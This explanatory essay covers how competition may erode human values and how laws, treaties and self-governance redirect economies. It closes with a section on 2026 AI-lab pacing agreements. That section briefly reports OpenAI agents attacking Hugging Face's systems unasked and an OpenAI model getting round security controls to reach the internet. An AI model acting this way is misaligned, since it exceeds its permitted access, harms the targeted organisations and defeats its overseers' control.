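If automated ports are cheaper to run, shippers will tend to send their cargo there, regardless of the terms of the dockworkers' next contract. Several writers on the long-term future apply the same reasoning to everything people value. They argue that, given enough time, competition will eliminate whatever doesn't help anyone compete, which might include leisure, art and even consciousness.

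Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the argument well known. Moloch, an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children, stands for competition that nobody coordinates. In one of Alexander's examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. One group then gives up art to gather more food and raise more young. Its descendants crowd out any group that doesn't do the same, so the art disappears even if every rat would rather have kept it.

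Alexander thinks four things have kept human societies from ending up like the island. Resources have been plentiful, even the harshest employer has to let workers sleep, firms and governments often gain by giving people what they want, and people sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all of these except coordination, which it could help or harm.

The economist Robin Hanson had already extended the idea to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Suppose colonists travel from star to star, using the materials around each one to build ships for the next journey. Even if most want to settle down, those at the frontier will always descend from colonists who built fast ships and left early. Hanson could therefore predict how colonists at the frontier would behave without knowing what colonists in general wanted. If burning up a whole solar system gets ships to the next one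 slightly sooner, the colonists at the frontier will be the ones who do it.

### A rich world with nobody to enjoy it

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described two ways a growing, technologically advanced civilisation could lose everything we care about. Both involve uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain as software.

In the first scenario, uploaded people hire specialised software to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and eventually to make decisions about their personal lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so they fall behind. In the end, the economy may consist of specialised modules that are not conscious, with nobody left to benefit from its wealth.

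In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but friendship, jokes, games and music have disappeared because they aren't profitable. The workers do only repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution wears human values away by default. He considers present prosperity weak evidence against it. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, which it has done partly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Uploaded minds could copy themselves in days or less. If nobody limited the copying, their numbers could grow faster than any economy and drive incomes down to subsistence.

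### The argument in five premises

The reasoning these writers share goes roughly as follows.

1. Some of what people value uses resources that could otherwise help them compete.
2. Groups that give up more of it gain resources faster.
3. Groups pass their priorities on to their successors, and new groups that give up even more keep appearing.
4. No authority, agreement or safe refuge allows a group to keep its values without losing ground.
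5. The competition lasts long enough for small advantages to add up.

If all of these hold, the share of resources that goes to such things shrinks towards zero.

A group's share of the world's wealth can shrink even as the amount it owns grows. Bostrom distinguishes groups that run out of resources and die from groups that survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps falling. He regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants their own community to continue would have less reason to object to that outcome.

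Groups pass on their priorities less reliably than the argument assumes. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a North American Christian sect that opposes birth control. In the mid-twentieth century, Hutterite women had about nine children each, a rate that should eventually make the group outnumber everyone else if it continued. But Hutterite families have since shrunk to about half that size, so even the values that helped the group grow did not pass unchanged to later generations.

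Alexander's remedy is a "Gardener", a power over the whole universe that optimises for human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that Alexander proposes this after warning that perfect central coordination risks producing a Stalin.

Carlsmith also separates two problems that the island example combines. If all the rats want art, they would all gain from an agreement to limit their numbers, and the difficulty is getting everyone to keep to it. If some rats want only more rats, they would have no reason to agree, and the others must either contain them or be outcompeted.

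### Whether anyone chose farming

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary.

Assadi's main historical example is farming. A hectare of crops feeds more people than a hectare of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected farming if they could have chosen together. He presents competition as a plausible but not settled explanation of the change.

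Ancient DNA partly supports him. The first farmers in Britain descended mostly from migrants whose ancestors had farmed in what is now Turkey, and only slightly from local foragers. But the first farmers in central Turkey descended largely from people who had foraged there, which suggests that the foragers took up farming without newcomers displacing them.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that people moved in and out of farming for a very long time. Experiments with wild wheat suggest that farmers could have domesticated it within a couple of centuries, yet in the Middle East this took about 3,000 years, which doesn't look like the result of a race to adopt farming. Graeber and Wengrow also point to peoples in California who knew of farming but didn't adopt it.

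The evidence on health is disputed too. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that disease marks a skeleton only if the person lives long enough for the bones to change. A cemetery with many marked skeletons may therefore hold people who survived illnesses that killed others quickly.

These doubts apply more to how farming began than to how it spread. Even if people experimented with crops for 3,000 years, their farming descendants could still have taken over most of the good land. Competition probably decided much of the outcome, but it worked slowly, and many people chose to plant.

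### What could stop the process

Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Separate powers that coordinated strongly could ban them by agreement. If defence were much easier than attack, a group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

Bostrom thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could stop competition from wearing human values away, because a country that taxed efficient but soulless activity to support worthwhile lives would fall behind countries that didn't. The term is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democracy, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone enforces, so it overlaps with what Assadi calls coordination.

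A world government would also have to last. Assadi observes that if one ruled for a million years and then broke up, it would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can support life.

On coordination, he stresses how hard it is to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. They could divide the land 60:40 and spare the soldiers, but the stronger country might then use its share to demand the rest. In future, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked correct but could pass off fake warheads as real ones. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

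The Andaman Islanders show how defence can protect a way of life. They kept foraging on their islands in the Indian Ocean long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because for most of that time farmers couldn't reach them. Something similar may happen in tens of billions of years, when the expansion of the universe will have cut groups of galaxies off from each other.

Assadi combines the three conditions in a lower bound:

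P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put these probabilities at 60%, 70% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, leaving aside the chance of extinction. Assadi gives no figures of his own. He wants to show that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence about at least one of the conditions.

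The bound holds only if competition is certain to take over when all three conditions are absent. Assadi concedes that today it often doesn't. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this puts them at a disadvantage. He suggests that technology has been changing too fast for selection to favour the institutions that suit it best, and that selection could catch up if technology stopped advancing. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test while technology is still changing.

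### Values that travel light

A group might also compete as hard as its rivals at first, and act on its values only once it was safe from those rivals. The earliest argument of this kind that Assadi knows of is by Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future. In 2012 Shulman imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians could spread almost as fast if they copied the Locusts until reaching the most distant galaxies, and only then used what they had gained to create happy lives.

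The Eudaimonians' disadvantage would be the extra data their probes carry. A self-copying space probe needs engines, fuel, factories and enormous stores of data. An instruction to create happy lives at the end would add perhaps a billionth to the data, and Shulman guessed that it might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more.

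Because the universe is expanding, probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light-years. The race is therefore finite, and a tiny disadvantage need not be fatal, as it would be in an endless race. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to keep the probes' instructions from mutating as genes do.

Hanson accepted that patient colonists could do this but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe would be easier than finding it in a person.

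In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano named a related idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that a group of people can match any strategy that an AI with unwanted aims and similar resources uses to gain influence, and decide later what to do with that influence. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group could copy its strategy. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with 1%, for a total of 99%.

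Christiano himself listed many ways in which the assumption could fail. They include the following:

- people may be unable to build AI that serves them as well as a rival AI serves itself
- their values may drift as the world changes
- the rival may be better at persuading people than they are at changing its aims
- it may threaten to kill people, who are more fragile than software
- many people may not try to gain long-run influence at all.

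Carlsmith adds that decent people may refuse to lie or steal to get ahead, while their rivals are willing to. He also gives a better reason to fear the Locusts than the weight of the Eudaimonians' baggage. If burning an entire galaxy for fuel made the next journey 1% faster, the Locusts would gain a lead of 100 million light-years over a distance of 10 billion. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as it helped them claim more, and to stop as unclaimed galaxies ran out. But if they had to burn nearly everything to keep up, they would have little left for happy lives. Nobody knows enough about travel between galaxies to say whether they would have to.

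Bostrom gives reasons why people might lose their values even if they could afford to keep them. If a million people would all like conscious, playful minds to exist in the distant future, each can reason that one contribution makes no difference and spend the money on something else. More efficient groups might also persuade governments to favour them, or steal from less efficient ones.

### What it costs to keep one's values

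The two sides disagree mainly about how much efficiency agents lose by keeping their values. Bostrom's hobbyists lose efficiency continually, whereas Shulman's Eudaimonians lose almost none until the race is over.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the cost matters. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each could grow at 3% a year by reinvesting as much as possible. The first does so, while the second spends part of its income on what it values, which lowers its growth rate in proportion. The table gives the second group's wealth as a share of the first's.

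| Spent on values | Growth per year | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of income | 2.997% | 97% | 75% |
| 1% of income | 2.97% | 75% | 5% |
| 10% of income | 2.7% | 5% | less than a trillionth |

Over 1,000 years, a group that gives up 1% stays a serious rival, while one that gives up 10% becomes marginal. Over 10,000 years, a group that gives up even 1% does not stay a serious rival.

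But nobody could grow at 3% for that long. In 10,000 years, the rival's wealth would multiply by about 10¹²⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. What matters is the total amount of growth, not the number of years. If the rival's wealth multiplies by G while the other group spends a share s of its income on its values, that group ends up with roughly

G⁻ˢ

times its rival's wealth. Even if G were 10⁸⁰, a group that spent 1% would still have about 16% as much as its rival. A limit on growth therefore protects cheap values much better than expensive ones.

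The protection works only if groups keep what they have once growth ends. If the richer group can conquer the poorer one, having three-quarters as much wealth may not be enough to protect the poorer group. The balance between attack and defence therefore matters more than a small difference in growth.

A group could avoid this loss altogether by reinvesting everything for 1,000 years and spending only afterwards. Competition between investors already favours such patience. But a group that values good lives now would be sacrificing those of everyone who lives in the meantime. The delay seems to do little harm in Shulman's example because it affects mostly machines, and even that assumes the probes can't suffer.

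### Whether goodness helps anyone win

Some values may cost less than nothing, like honesty in a café that depends on regular customers.

Alexander hints at a stronger claim, that human values tend to defeat whatever opposes them. He personifies them as the god Elua, whose enemies keep meeting with unfortunate accidents. Carlsmith doubts that goodness has this power in general. If goodness is just one way of ranking outcomes among many, it is unclear why it should have an advantage over a wish to make as many paperclips as possible.

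Some things humans value might still survive because they are useful. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any mind clever enough to model itself and the world would be conscious. If it would, even a universe of Locusts would contain a great deal of experience, though not necessarily pleasant. He is less hopeful about kindness, because competitors gain by cooperating with those who can repay them, and that gives them no reason to look after the weak.

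Art and play might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail does by showing the bird's fitness. Bostrom is sceptical. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and future minds might prove their abilities by being inspected. Displays can also be pure waste, as when rival chiefs at some potlatch ceremonies in the Pacific Northwest destroyed huge amounts of property to show their rank.

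Some of what people value therefore survives competition because it happens to be useful. Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition might turn out better than its critics fear, but that the chance of a terrible outcome is still too high to accept.

### When choice could replace competition

Competition doesn't have to go on forever. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) describes a possible point in history after which people, or other agents, decide which large forces shape the world. Until now, forces such as evolution and markets have produced new forces without foresight. After the transition, the agents making these decisions could see a new force coming and choose whether to allow it.

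For this to happen, a powerful enough agent or group would have to understand the long-term effects of its actions, care about them and coordinate well enough to act. According to the paper, humanity falls far short on all three counts, but not completely. The paper says that a democracy with sufficiently well-informed voters could pass through the transition, and so could many groups with different aims, as long as they could prevent outcomes that none of them wanted.

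Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D expect AI to affect the transition in conflicting ways. It could improve forecasts and make agreements easier to negotiate and enforce. But companies run by AI might have no owners or employees with a conscience to restrain them, and competition between such companies could make it harder to pursue any aim except growth. Their best guess is that the transition will very probably happen at some point, for some agents, but they give no date and no detailed argument for this. They also accept that the world might grow complicated faster than anyone learns to steer it.

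The transition could also let a small group that met all the conditions impose its preferences on everyone who lived afterwards, and Bostrom warns that a singleton might become an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove. The case for taking that risk depends heavily on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to hold human values. If Shulman is right that the disadvantage is small, people could leave much of the competition running and still keep most of what they care about.

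## Whether law and agreement can redirect the economy

A society can use laws and taxes to change how much it costs a firm to act decently. Doing so also tests whether the economy has a goal of its own. If output settles into a new pattern after the rules change, the economy was simply responding to the rules. If firms evade the new rules or get them repealed, and the old outcome returns, the economy behaves more as if it had a goal. Post-growth economists would change many rules at once, but narrow changes test this more clearly.

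### A toll on the narrow road

Without a toll, Pigou's drivers all take the narrow road and spend an hour on it. Suppose the city charges a toll there that drivers dislike as much as half an hour of travel. When a share x of the drivers uses the narrow road, the trip and toll together are as bad for each of them as x + ½ hours of travel, compared with one hour on the wide road. Drivers still choose selfishly, but they now switch roads until the two options are equally bad, which happens when x is ½. This even split gives the lowest possible average travel time, 45 minutes.

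The toll alone makes no driver better off. Half drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30, and the rest drive for an hour. If the city shares the toll money equally among all the drivers, each gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

Pigou proposed taxes of this kind in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A corrective tax should equal the harm that one more user would do to others under the best outcome rather than the present one. When everyone is on the narrow road, one more driver delays the others by a total of an hour. But a toll worth a full hour would empty the narrow road, and everyone would spend an hour on the wide one. The city therefore has to know how delays change with traffic and how much drivers would pay to save time.

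A rough estimate can still help a lot. A toll worth only 15 minutes would leave three-quarters of the drivers on the narrow road and cut the average trip to just under 49 minutes, achieving three-quarters of the possible time savings.

Stockholm's congestion charge came close to being an experiment in whether law can change economic behaviour. From January to July 2006, drivers had to pay to cross into or out of the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended. When a permanent charge began in August 2007, traffic fell again by roughly the same amount.

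### Sulphur and ozone

A regulator who doesn't know the right price can fix the quantity instead. Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and a new law allows 100 tonnes in total. Each station receives 50 allowances, each permitting one tonne. Removing a tonne costs the first station £100 and the second £500. If both cut their emissions by half, they spend £30,000 together. If the first removes all its sulphur dioxide and sells its allowances to the second, the same total cut costs £10,000, and the regulator doesn't need to know either station's costs.

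The United States began trading sulphur allowances in 1995 to reduce acid rain. According to the economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, power stations' emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Railway deregulation also contributed to the fall by making it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming.

The market also followed the letter of the law in a way that legislators might not have wanted. The law treated every tonne of emissions the same, although a tonne does more harm near a city. In 2018 Ron Chan, Nicholas Muller and colleagues estimated that trading had saved about $210 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emissions standard. But they also estimated that it had caused about $2.4 billion more damage to health than if every station had kept to its own allocation, because stations in the thinly populated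 West had sold allowances to stations in the East.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 98% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals since 1990. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

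The Montreal Protocol made it costly for countries to stay out, because members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members. Members also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. It helped that a few companies made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for years, then came out in favour of international limits in 1986.

Some producers broke the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back. The recovery test supports the treaty in this case, because the system returned to the outcome governments had chosen after illegal production disturbed it.

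### Capture, relocation and tax competition

Firms can also change the rules. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual result, because industries seek regulation that protects them. If a rule transfers £1 from each of 50 million passengers to five airlines, each airline gains £10 million and will lobby hard to keep the rule, while hardly any passenger will campaign against it to save £1.

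The American airline industry is the standard example of regulatory capture, and it shows that capture can be reversed even after decades. Between 1950 and 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Flights within California, which the board didn't regulate, cost about half as much as flights of similar length elsewhere. But in 1978 Congress voted to open the industry to competition, against the wishes of most large airlines, and it later closed the board.

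A firm that can't change a rule may be able to move away from it. The United States cut its limit on airborne lead by 90% in 2008. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that battery recycling then shifted to Mexico, where more babies were born underweight near the recycling plants. Such moves seem to be the exception in American industry. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker found that air pollution from American manufacturing fell by about 60% between 1990 and 2008, mostly because factories made the same products more cleanly.

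Companies can move profits between countries more easily than factories. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman report that the world's average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, as countries competed to attract companies. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals. In 2025, after the United States threatened to retaliate, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the minimum tax. Even so, rich countries collect about as much corporate tax relative to GDP as they did in the 1980s, partly because profits have grown.

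These cases show resistance but no single goal behind it. The airlines wanted less competition, the battery recyclers wanted cheap disposal, and DuPont stopped resisting once it could profit from the change. A new rule creates supporters as well as opponents, since firms that have paid for cleaner equipment don't want to be undercut by rivals that haven't. Resistance does the most damage when firms or profits can cross borders cheaply and governments compete to attract them.

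### Rules that users make for themselves

Strong coordination is one of Assadi's three conditions for escaping a future that competition determines, and it doesn't always need a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common alpine pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check compliance by looking at each other's hay.

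In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet:

- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say for the users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- governments that respect the users' right to organise
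- for large resources, small groups that work within larger ones.

Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for these conditions. Most of the evidence comes from people who live near each other and share a resource they can see, so it applies less well to companies on different continents.

Change can also come from a firm's owners. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which includes concern for other people, rather than the value of their shares. Milton Friedman had said that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if doing good later costs no more than avoiding the harm. Suppose a factory earns an extra £100,000 by dumping waste in a river, and the clean-up would cost £300,000. Shareholders who gave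 away the whole gain could pay for only a third of the clean-up, so those who care about the river should tell the factory's managers not to dump.

A takeover can lead a company to pollute even if most of its shareholders would have voted against it. Suppose a factory is worth £10 million if it stays clean and £11 million if it dumps waste, and a buyer offers £10.5 million. Each small shareholder knows that one sale won't decide the outcome and accepts the 5% gain, so the buyer takes over and the factory dumps waste. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift" and want shareholders to vote on such policies directly. Votes would still be allocated by shares owned, so people downstream who own none would have no say.

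### AI companies that ask to be slowed down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories work within this system, and what they describe is close to system-level misalignment.

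The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated research, but they didn't ask for a pause. They also disagreed among themselves. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

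Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first of these.

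The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of them got round security controls and reached the internet without permission. On 29 September, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that the accord is not legally enforceable.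 None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop its models.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

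These arrangements only partly meet Ostrom's conditions. Few companies are at the frontier, and evaluators have started to monitor at least one of them from inside. But the accord sets no penalties, and the companies may not be free to organise. An agreement between rivals to slow down can look like a cartel, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American competition law might prevent such an agreement. Amodei likewise thinks that some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

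### Sincere wishes or good strategy

On one reading, the companies mean what they say, but competition keeps them from acting on it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

The Chinese version of UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, but that Amodei proposes a legal one of about 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones. A company that feared losing ground to its rivals would behave like this, accepting a short delay on its own but a longer one only if they had to wait too.

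In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that competition can improve safety through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices to attract staff. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to compete on speed as well as safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the added speed, because he considers Anthropic's safety practices far from adequate.

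The statements can also be read as partly strategic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. The sale in November raised $81.3 billion. A leading company may gain from rules that hold every company in place, and a delay also postpones enormous spending on computing. OpenAI's record gives further grounds for suspicion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute calls a minor safety provision.

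David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually takes years and happens out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is public and voters are already wary of the industry. Amodei says his rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would leave a regulator to decide where the frontier begins. Small companies could be exempt or face heavy costs, depending on that decision.

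The proposals can be good even if they are self-interested. DuPont had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs, and those limits are helping the ozone layer recover. The Montreal Protocol worked because it bound companies whatever their motives, which a voluntary accord can't do.

The kind of rule that would help depends on what the companies want. Suppose a laboratory rates each outcome from 0 to 4.

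| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 0 |
| It races, and mostly fears an unsafe race | 2 | 1 |
| It races, and mostly wants to win | 4 | 1 |

A laboratory that mostly fears an unsafe race will slow down if it is sure its rival will too, so trustworthy evaluators might be enough. One that mostly wants to win will race whatever its rival does, and only a penalty will stop it. OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards fits the first kind, but the second kind would also have good reason to make it. Amodei thinks only a law can ensure that all companies comply.

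The pauses refute the strongest claim about competition, that no company can stop while others continue. Stopping for a few weeks has not ruined either company. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the company also joined a major share index and received a favourable broker's rating that day.

The companies also gave up fairly little by pausing. OpenAI stopped after a security failure, when carrying on had obvious risks, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. Both readings can therefore be partly true of the same company. Amodei has said Anthropic will wait longer if its progress on security is not good enough by January. Extending the delay while its rivals trained larger models would set Anthropic back much more than the first six weeks did, and would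 be much better evidence that a company can put its stated values ahead of its competitive position.
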